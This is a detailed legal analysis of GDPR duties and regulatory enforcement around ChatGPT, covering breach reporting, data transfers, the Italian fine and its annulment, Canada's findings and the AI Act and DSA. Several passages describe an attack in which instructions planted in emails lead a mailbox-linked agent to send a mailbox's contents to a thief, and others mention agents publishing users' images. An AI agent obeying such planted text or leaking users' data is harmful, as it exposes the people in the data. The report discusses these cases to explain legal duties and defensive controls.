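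Under Article 32, the controller and the processor must each take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost, and test them regularly. OpenAI secures its servers, while the customer decides who has an account, which mailboxes to link and how long to keep chats. The state of the art includes known methods of attack. Radware published its attack on linked mailboxes in 2025, so a firm that links its mailboxes now could not persuade a regulator that instructions planted in emails were unforeseeable. The firm could meet part of the testing duty by sending its own staff emails containing harmless planted instructions and counting how many the agent follows.

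Finally, Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, legislation and explicit consent. If an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can demand that a human review the decision.

Suppose the accounting firm receives 300 job applications, has ChatGPT rank them, and a manager reads only the top 50. ChatGPT alone has rejected the other 250 people. Adding a manager who clicks "approve" would not help much. The Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. The manager must look at the applications and be able to overrule the ranking. A log in which nobody ever moved an applicant up from the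 bottom 250 would be good evidence that the review was a formality.

In August 2026, the CNIL announced in *Décisions automatisées* that the Dutch data protection authority, working with the CNIL, had fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about individual drivers. A French human rights group had complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers about software that suspended them or removed them from the platform. Uber's system was not a chatbot, but Article 22 of the GDPR applies to any software that makes such decisions.

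### Transfers to the United States

Personal data may leave the EU only if the GDPR's protection goes with them. The simplest route is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects data well enough. Otherwise, the exporter usually signs standard contractual clauses written by the Commission, in which the importer promises European levels of protection.

EU customers contract with OpenAI Ireland, which sends data on to the American company by one of these two routes. EU customers remain responsible for choosing a processor that transfers data lawfully. British customers contract directly with the American company, under the same clauses with a British supplement.

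The adequacy decision for the United States, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023 and covers only companies that sign up to it. The Court of Justice struck down its two predecessors, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, because American surveillance did not meet EU standards of privacy and redress (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025).

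The framework was still in force in November 2026, with more than 3,700 participants, but it faces two threats. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, lost a challenge to it in the EU's General Court in September 2025 and appealed. He argues that the American court that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance is not independent, and that the safeguards on bulk collection by intelligence agencies are too weak. According to the notice on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, he wants the Court of Justice to annul the framework itself instead of sending the case back. If the court does so, the framework would end with that judgment.

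The other threat comes from the US Supreme Court, which in *Trump v. Slaughter* upheld the president's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The Commission enforces the promises companies make under the framework, and the EU's decision refers to its independence. noyb warned of major consequences in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, and in July the EDPB asked the European Commission to review the framework. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reports that officials on both sides see no threat to it. The American official said the trade commissioners could still enforce the companies' promises. Max Schrems of noyb, whose cases ended the two earlier arrangements, said in August that his lawyers were drafting a new challenge.

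The effect on a firm that uses ChatGPT depends on which argument wins. At the conference Duball covered, Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said that the American ruling mainly affects the framework's commercial side and leaves the other transfer routes unaffected. This is persuasive because the standard clauses do not depend on the Federal Trade Commission. If Schrems won on the argument about the Federal Trade Commission, OpenAI could continue transferring data under the clauses, which its contract already provides for.

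Latombe's surveillance argument would do more damage if it succeeded. Since the 2020 judgment, anyone who relies on the clauses has had to check whether the destination country's law lets the importer keep its promises. If the Court found the US surveillance safeguards inadequate, that check would be much harder to pass for transfers to the United States, whatever the contract said.

### The Belgian order to a chatbot app

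A Belgian case against a company that runs its own chatbots was decided on two of these duties, the legal basis and the notice. The company's app lets people create personalised chatbots, and users had complained that it had no valid legal basis for training and running its models on their conversations. The regulator published its decision on 17 November 2026. The announcement, Autorité de protection des données' *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*, does not name the company.

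The authority accepted legitimate interest as the basis for training on ordinary conversations. It found that the company needed the data to make its replies more coherent and relevant, that chatbot users can reasonably expect this, and that the company had safeguards in place. For sensitive conversations, including those from which someone could infer a person's health, sexual orientation or religion, it found that the company needed explicit consent and did not have it.

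It had also told users too little about how it used both kinds of data. The company corrected its privacy policy for ordinary conversations during the case. The authority reprimanded the company and gave it four months to fix its training on sensitive conversations and what it told users about that training. After that, the company would have to pay €1,000 a day for each failing it had not fixed. The parties had 30 days to appeal.

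The first half of the decision helps OpenAI and any other developer that trains on chats. It takes a more generous view of what users can expect than the EDPB's opinion does. But the authority limited its finding to this context, and a regulator could weigh the same interest differently for a general assistant, with which people share tax returns and details of their divorces.

The requirement for explicit consent to use sensitive chats is hard to meet because a company cannot know in advance which chats will be sensitive. A conversation about food, for example, becomes health data when the user mentions an allergy. The company can ask every user for explicit consent, or it can filter out such chats and accept that the filter will miss some. A clinic whose developer wants to train on patients' questions in practice has to ask for consent, because nearly all the questions concern health and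 a filter would remove them.

### When to report a breach

Article 33 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires a controller to report a personal data breach to its supervisory authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people. Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected as well if the risk to them is likely to be high. The controller need not do so if the data were unreadable to anyone who obtained them without authorisation, for example because of encryption, or if it has since removed the high risk. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead.

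The controller must keep a record of every breach, including those it does not report.

The 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach starts when the controller is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. If a stranger sends a company proof that they received a customer's data, the 72 hours start immediately, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). A company that does not know the full extent of a breach can report what it knows and add the rest in stages. The law firm Wyrick Robbins warns in *5 Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Final Guidelines* that a company probably can't delay the start of the 72 hours by doing its risk assessment first.

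A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay, but it has no 72-hour limit. The controller's 72 hours normally start when it is told. If a fault at OpenAI exposed business chats, each customer would have to decide whether to report it, relying mostly on what OpenAI told them. OpenAI is the controller for personal accounts, so it would have to report a fault in those itself.

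The caching fault of March 2023 was a breach even though it was accidental, and it passes the lower threshold. A stranger who has a subscriber's name, email address and partial card details can write a convincing fraudulent message, so OpenAI could hardly have claimed that the breach was unlikely to put subscribers at risk. It is less clear that the risk was high, since few people's payment details are thought to have reached anyone, but OpenAI told the affected subscribers anyway.

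OpenAI could not have reported the fault of 20 March 2023 to a single lead authority. A company with no establishment in the EU must report to the authority of every country where people are affected, a point the EDPB settled in a revision of its guidelines dated 28 March 2023. OpenAI's Irish company became the controller for European users only in February 2024, according to ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny*.

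A repaired flaw that nobody is known to have exploited may not be a notifiable breach. Parameter used only its own test accounts when it opened private chats through a shared link, so its tests gave nobody access to another person's data. According to the EDPB, not all security incidents are personal data breaches. Its guidelines give a similar example, in which a web host finds that a coding error lets any customer open another's account. Without evidence that anyone exploited the error, there may be nothing to notify, but the web host's clients may still have to record the incident, and the error may show that security was inadequate.

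That conclusion depends on how far back the logs go and what they record. If OpenAI logged every time a shared page loaded code from the unusual YouTube address in Parameter's attack, finding no such loads would be strong evidence that nobody had used the attack. Without those logs, "no known use" would mean only that nobody had complained. If a search next year found a real victim, the 72-hour notification period would start then.

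In the third case, an agent follows instructions hidden in an email and sends the contents of a mailbox to a thief. Suppose the mailbox belonged to an employee of the accounting firm and held 20,000 messages, 200 of them with special category data. The firm is the controller and must report the theft. It must also tell the people in the emails, because the thief can read about their tax, debts and health, which makes the risk high. The firm has 30,000 correspondents across 200 mailboxes, an average of at least 150 per mailbox. Writing to a few hundred people is not a disproportionate effort.

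After a data breach, an organisation should not warn only the people most at risk. The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Data Breach Notification* (2021) discusses a supermarket chain whose email accounts had secretly forwarded messages to an outsider. The outsider obtained data on 99 employees, but the chain told only the ten whose full payroll details had leaked. The EDPB considered that the chain should have told all 99.

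If the attack works like Radware's, the firm may never learn of the theft. The 72 hours don't begin until the firm knows, but it must still have measures in place to detect breaches, and the EDPB points out that a regulator can punish poor security and a failure to notify as separate violations. A log of which messages the agent opened might reveal the theft, and it would let the firm warn the people in 40 stolen messages instead of everyone in the mailbox.

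### Which control reduces which risk

| Control | Main risk it reduces | Evidence | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business accounts | Training on the organisation's data, and consumer terms governing it | The images that OpenAI's agents posted came from personal accounts; the order to produce 20 million chats excluded business customers | Planted instructions, stolen logins |
| Redaction before pasting | Exposure of names if a chat leaks | An agent still named 67% of forum users after researchers had removed direct identifiers | Identification from the remaining details |
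| Connector limits | Theft through planted instructions | Radware's attack needed a mailbox and an open web connection in one session | Theft of whatever the agent can still reach |
| Retention settings | How much a thief, an administrator or a court can obtain | OpenAI could not produce chats it had already deleted on schedule | Copies in other stores; everything newer than the limit |
| Staff rules | Pasting into personal accounts | Samsung recorded three disclosures in about three weeks; no measurement of how far rules help | Staff who ignore or misread the rules |

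A firm should start with a business account, because without one it has no processor contract and can't control the other settings. It should get the account directly from OpenAI or from a supplier it can check, because Dragos caught middlemen reading prompts.

Redaction suits single documents. An accountant can replace a client's name with "Client 17", keep a separate record of who that is, and still get a good summary. A single letter should be harder to trace than a forum user's collected posts, unless its details identify the client, as a description of the only shipyard in a small port would. Redaction does little to protect a mailbox linked to ChatGPT, because the agent reads the original emails.

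For an organisation that links accounts to ChatGPT, connector limits matter most because they still apply when an attacker has manipulated the model. The accounting firm's closed archive and list of approved recipients are both such limits. No public study has measured how many thefts these limits prevent in real offices, so the argument for them is based on how the attacks work.

A firm that sets retention to the 90-day minimum may lose the records it needs to investigate a theft. It can keep the log of the agent's actions longer than the text of the chats, which preserves most of the evidence with less of the private content.

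Staff rules have the weakest evidence behind them. Samsung's limit of 1,024 bytes per prompt would still let an employee enter a client's name, address and diagnosis. Users in Tran and colleagues' survey shared health details even though they considered their chats sensitive, so a general warning is unlikely to change much. In the WhatsApp case that Lexgo reports, the Belgian authority stressed the need for concrete internal guidelines for managers. For ChatGPT, a concrete rule would name the approved account, list what nobody may paste into it, such as medical certificates, and give the person to call within an hour of a mistake. Employees who fear punishment are unlikely to make that call, and the firm may then learn of the disclosure from the client.

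## Enforcement against OpenAI in Europe and elsewhere

Regulators in several countries began investigating OpenAI in the spring of 2023, a few months after it launched ChatGPT. In Europe, only Italy's Garante has issued a final decision about the launch. It fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court annulled the decision in 2026 without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

### The Italian orders of 2023

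The Garante opened its investigation after press reports of the caching fault of 20 March 2023 and soon widened it to the whole service. On 30 March its president issued an emergency order for OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante suspected that OpenAI had not properly informed people about its use of their data and had no legal basis for training. ChatGPT also gave false information about people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms set a minimum of 13. OpenAI cut off access from Italy.

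On 11 April the Garante suspended the order subject to nine conditions. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), its later decision to fine OpenAI, lists them in full. OpenAI had to publish a notice covering both users and non-users of ChatGPT, and let both groups object to training. It had to let people correct false data about themselves, or have the data erased if correction was technically impossible. It had to use consent or legitimate interest, rather than its contract with users, as the legal basis for training. The Garante also required age checks and an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites, with content agreed in advance.

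OpenAI wrote on 28 April that it had met the seven conditions due by the end of the month, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. It had chosen legitimate interest as its legal basis for using personal data to train its models. Its only answer on correcting false data was that it was still working on the problem and that people could send in requests.

OpenAI hired Yoti to check users' ages. Yoti can estimate someone's age from a selfie with an average error of 1.79 years, so some 12-year-olds will pass and some 14-year-olds will fail. Users could instead show an identity document or a credit card. Yoti passed only the result to OpenAI, but people still had to give a second company a photo or a document to use OpenAI's service.

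Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that the emergency order achieved a good deal even though the later fine was overturned. The best evidence is OpenAI's 2024 statement to the Garante that non-users could not opt out of training until the Garante intervened. Users had been able to opt out through a form since February 2023. On 25 April, five days before the Garante's deadline, OpenAI added a setting to turn off chat history and training, which the order may also have hastened.

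### The €15 million fine

The Garante notified OpenAI of formal charges on 26 January 2024. It adopted its decision, which included a three-part fine, on 2 November and announced it on 20 December.

| Violation | Fine |
|---|---|
| No proof of a legal basis before training, poor privacy information, no age checks | €9,000,000 |
| Failure to run the information campaign as ordered | €5,680,000 |
| Failure to report the March 2023 fault to the Garante | €320,000 |

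The total was 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 turnover of about €948 million. The Garante also ordered a new six-month information campaign.

The Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had settled on any legal basis for the training by 30 November 2022, the day it launched ChatGPT. The first draft of OpenAI's written assessment dated from 24 February 2023. The Garante did not decide whether a legitimate interest could justify the training.

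OpenAI argued that the GDPR began to apply only when Europeans discovered its "research preview" and used it as a service. The Garante replied that the GDPR's application depends on what the company intended to offer, and that a free, simple website open to the whole world showed that intention. The Garante's argument is stronger, because on OpenAI's view a company could ignore the GDPR until its product became popular.

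More than a third of the fine concerned the information campaign. On 15 May 2023 OpenAI placed notices in two newspapers, one of which also ran an interview with OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, but it had not agreed the content with the Garante first. The Garante objected three days later. OpenAI called this a misunderstanding and offered to run another campaign.

The smallest part of the fine concerned the caching fault, which may have exposed the data of 440 people in Italy. OpenAI had reported the fault to the Irish regulator on 23 March 2023, within 72 hours, expecting it to tell the other regulators. But OpenAI's Irish company did not exist until the following day, so the Garante held that OpenAI should have reported the fault to it directly. The Garante treated the violation as minor, partly because OpenAI had told the Irish regulator and repaired the fault quickly.

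The Garante kept only the violations it considered finished. It sent the matters it considered ongoing, including ChatGPT's false statements about people, to Ireland. OpenAI challenged this division in court.

### The annulment

OpenAI gave the court ten reasons to annul the decision. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). The Tribunale di Roma (2026), or Court of Rome, annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The court's reasoning, which became public on 28 May, deals only with OpenAI's first argument, that the Garante had no power to decide the case.

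Before OpenAI had an establishment in the EU, each national authority could act on ChatGPT's effects in its own country. On 15 February 2024 Ireland's DPC recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's only EU establishment and became its lead authority under the one-stop shop. The Garante had notified OpenAI of its charges 20 days earlier, and it decided the case almost nine months later.

The GDPR has no rule for cases already open when a company sets up in the EU. In a July 2019 opinion, the EDPB concluded that the authority handling such a case must transfer it to the new lead authority unless it has already made a final decision. The opinion is not binding, but the judge, Damiana Colla, treated it as authoritative guidance. She found that the Garante had opened its proceedings lawfully but should have transferred them to the Irish authority in February 2024.

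The Garante argued that the opinion covered only continuing violations. OpenAI's failure to report the caching fault, for instance, was complete when the 72-hour deadline passed in March 2023. The opinion says its questions "mainly" concern continuing violations, and the judge read "mainly" as showing that the EDPB had not meant to exclude finished ones. Continuing violations are the main case because a company is more likely to move while a long violation is under way.

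She also relied on legal certainty. If competence depended on whether a violation had ended, a court would have to examine the violation before it knew whether the regulator could act, and two authorities might each handle part of the same case. The Garante's decision shows how fine the distinction between ended and continuing violations can be. It treated OpenAI's failure to identify a legal basis as having ended on launch day, but treated the question of whether legitimate interest was a suitable basis as continuing and left it to Ireland.

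The judge noted that other authorities investigating OpenAI had sent their files to Dublin. Under the GDPR, national authorities can still handle purely local cases, take provisional measures in an emergency, and act if the lead authority declines a case, but she found that none of these exceptions applied. In an emergency, an authority could still temporarily block a service in its own country, much as the Garante did in 2023.

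Each side paid its own legal costs because the questions were new. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court, after the reasoning came out. No appeal had been reported by early June 2026.

### Whether any authority can still act

In *Establish, Then Escape?*, published in June 2026, the legal scholar Theodore Christakis and the lawyer Giulio Monga argue that the court took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could take it over. A lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI had none in Ireland when it launched ChatGPT. Christakis and Monga doubt that Ireland can punish conduct that had ended in other countries before OpenAI set up there. If they are right, no authority can now punish OpenAI for what it did in Italy in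 early 2023.

They give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company with a popular chatbot and no EU establishment. About a dozen European authorities are investigating it separately. If it opened an office in one EU country and had it recognised a month before the first fine, all the pending cases would have to move there. The new lead authority might then be unable to punish earlier violations elsewhere.

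The Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm is more optimistic, writing in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) that the file merely moves to the Irish regulator, which will presumably deal with the alleged violations. Under the EDPB's opinion, which supports this view, the case continues before the new lead authority, which can use the evidence already collected.

Both views depend on whether competence is based on where the company is established when the regulator decides or where it was established when it broke the law. Either rule, applied consistently, leaves a regulator with competence. If the time of the decision counts, as the Court of Rome held, the Irish regulator gained the case when the Italian one lost it. If the time of the violation counts, the Irish regulator cannot punish what OpenAI did in Italy in early 2023, but the Italian regulator never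 lost its power to do so and the judgment is wrong.

An Irish court could open the gap by choosing the second answer after the Italian court had applied the first, since neither court has to follow the other. Only the Court of Justice can settle the point for the whole EU, and Christakis and Monga suggest that it should.

Legal certainty is a good reason to use a fixed date, which is easier to apply than a distinction between finished and continuing violations. But the date on which the regulator notifies its charges would be just as certain as the date of its final decision, and a company could not escape that regulator by moving afterwards. The Garante would have kept its case under that rule. The court could not easily adopt it, because the EDPB had chosen the final decision as the cut-off, partly to avoid a situation in which no authority considered itself in charge.

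A company cannot move its case with a letterbox office, since the EDPB requires a real establishment with a lasting purpose. This requirement is a small obstacle for a company that would want a European office anyway. ITPro reported that OpenAI opened a Dublin office in September 2023, five months before the change took effect. The court did not find that OpenAI chose the timing to avoid the Italian case.

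### The European taskforce and the Irish regulator

The EDPB set up a ChatGPT taskforce in April 2023 so that national authorities could coordinate their investigations. Its report of May 2024 offered only "preliminary views", because the investigations were ongoing. On accuracy, the taskforce considered that telling users ChatGPT may be wrong is useful but does not satisfy the GDPR. This view supports noyb in its dispute with OpenAI over disclaimers. The taskforce also considered that OpenAI could not transfer its legal obligations to users by stating in its terms that they are responsible for what they type.

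The Cross-Border Data Forum lists investigations in Spain, Poland, France and several German states. None had led to a published final decision on the launch period by March 2026. Shortly after the Italian fine, an official from one authority had said that its decision on OpenAI was ready and would appear soon.

These cases now largely depend on Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). Its known work on OpenAI consists of its review of ChatGPT Agent before the EU launch, the access complaint it closed in 2025, and noyb's two pending complaints. It has not publicly announced a formal inquiry into the company.

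The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) has been tougher on X, the social network whose parent group makes the chatbot Grok. In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. The DPC later opened a formal inquiry into that training, according to a summary of its work in 2025. In February 2026 it opened another inquiry, into sexualised images of real people, including children, that Grok had apparently created (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

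The DPC can therefore act quickly against an AI company and get results without fines. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train on public posts after pressure from the regulator. When it resumed almost a year later, it had added better notices and an easier way to object. But an agreement between a regulator and a company rarely clarifies the law for other companies. It also leaves people who think their data were misused in 2022 without a ruling on their case.

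Critics doubt that Dublin will provide one. noyb says that companies have paid only 0.6% of the fines the Irish regulator has imposed on them. This is partly because the courts are slow, and billions of euros of those fines are still under appeal. The regulator did fine TikTok about €530 million in 2025. In the same month as the Italian judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon because the regulator there had not properly examined whether the company was at fault, although the court largely upheld the regulator's findings of violations.

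### Cases outside the EU

Countries outside the EU and its one-stop shop did not have to wait for Ireland's regulator to act. Their data protection laws resemble the GDPR in many ways, but their cases against OpenAI ended very differently.

| Country | Company | Outcome | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | OpenAI | A warning not to collect sensitive data without consent, and to explain its use of data in Japanese | June 2023 |
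| South Korea | OpenAI | A fine of 3.6 million won (about $2,800) for not reporting the March 2023 fault | July 2023 |
| United Kingdom | Snap, whose My AI chatbot used OpenAI's technology | Case closed after Snap improved its risk assessment | May 2024 |
| Brazil | Meta | A ban on training with Brazilians' posts, lifted after Meta agreed to changes | July to August 2024 |
| Canada | OpenAI | Violations found; OpenAI made commitments, with no fine announced | May 2026 |

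South Korea and Italy fined OpenAI for the same omission. The fault affected 687 people in South Korea and 440 in Italy, yet the Italian fine was more than 100 times larger. Neither fine would deter a company of OpenAI's size from repeating the omission. South Korea's regulator acted faster, fining OpenAI a little over four months after the fault.

The British and Brazilian cases concern other companies but show how those regulators approach similar products. Britain's regulator suspected that Snap had not properly assessed the risks of My AI, particularly for children, and dropped the case once the company had done so. Brazil's regulator stopped Meta's AI training before negotiating, as Italy's had done with ChatGPT. Because the United Kingdom is no longer part of the EU's one-stop shop, its regulator could also act against OpenAI directly.

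Canada carried out the most thorough investigation of OpenAI outside Europe. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada announced it on 4 April 2023. According to the Ontario Bar Association's *AI Innovation Meets Privacy Regulation*, the investigation covered the training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The federal commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published their findings on 6 May 2026 in *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

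Canadian privacy regulators found that OpenAI had collected far more personal information than it should have, including details of people's health and political views and information about children. It had not obtained valid consent, and many users did not know that it trained models on their chats. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI's ChatGPT*, the company had also released ChatGPT without fully dealing with privacy risks it knew about.

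The four regulators agreed on the facts but disagreed on whether OpenAI had solved the problem. The federal commissioner considered the complaint "conditionally resolved", mainly because OpenAI now filters much of the personal information out of its training data and has retired the models it trained unlawfully. British Columbia and Alberta considered it unresolved because their laws have different consent requirements, which, in their view, a model trained on scraped data still breaks. Quebec also found the consent problem unresolved. The federal and provincial views are compatible, since filtering can reduce the risk of harm without obtaining consent from the people whose data remain.

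OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it now handles some correction requests through web search, so that ChatGPT's reply uses current information about the person. This works only when ChatGPT searches the web. OpenAI can also block particular details about a public figure while still letting ChatGPT answer other questions about them. In 2024 it had told noyb that it could not correct a public figure's date of birth.

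OpenAI also promised that, within three months, people using ChatGPT on the web without logging in would see a notice before their first question that OpenAI may review their chats and train on them. Within six months, it would present data more clearly to people who request their information, and test whether its models refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' young relatives. It must report to the regulators every quarter until it has met all its commitments.

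The Canadian investigation took just over three years, while Italy fined OpenAI 19 months after its emergency order. However, other regulators can use Canada's findings on consent and accuracy, whereas the Italian findings no longer have legal force.

### The AI Act and the Digital Services Act

Two other EU laws give regulators power over ChatGPT without replacing the GDPR. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks. It requires companies that make general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained them on, and the European Commission enforces the rules for these companies. The summary will not list individual pages, but it could help people who have never used ChatGPT find out whether OpenAI is likely to have collected pages about them.

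ComplexDiscovery's *Ireland's AI regulator role gets a hard look at Dublin Tech Summit* reported a provisional deal to delay the AI Act's stricter duties for "high-risk" uses until late 2027 and 2028, and concluded that the GDPR was still the main AI law for most organisations. Recruitment is one of the high-risk uses, so the accounting firm that has ChatGPT rank job applicants would have duties under the AI Act as well as under the GDPR's rule on automated decisions.

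The Digital Services Act sets rules for online services, with extra duties for those that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, the first time it had designated an AI chatbot. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the end of December as the deadline for compliance, while Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) gives January 2027. The company has four months to comply from the day the Commission notifies it, which may explain the difference.

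OpenAI will have to assess the risks its service poses to fundamental rights, including the protection of personal data, and pay for an independent audit every year. The Commission supervises these duties itself, even though OpenAI has its European base in Ireland, and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. For example, the Commission could examine how OpenAI assessed the risk that its agents would publish users' images, while the DPC examined whether publishing them broke the GDPR.

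Some of these duties are hard to apply to a chatbot. Very large services must offer at least one way of recommending content that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules* suggests that turning off memory and using a temporary chat might be enough. But within a single conversation, ChatGPT still uses what the user has already revealed, such as an illness or a job, to answer later questions. If the Commission decided that this also counts as profiling, OpenAI would have to offer a version that answers each question without using earlier messages.

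The rules on advertising are easier to apply. Very large services must keep a public archive of the ads they show, and OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in 31 markets a week before the designation. The archive must list who paid for each ad and whether the advertiser targeted particular groups. Researchers could use it to check whether companies target ChatGPT users by age or location, but it would not show which chats OpenAI used to choose an ad for a particular person.
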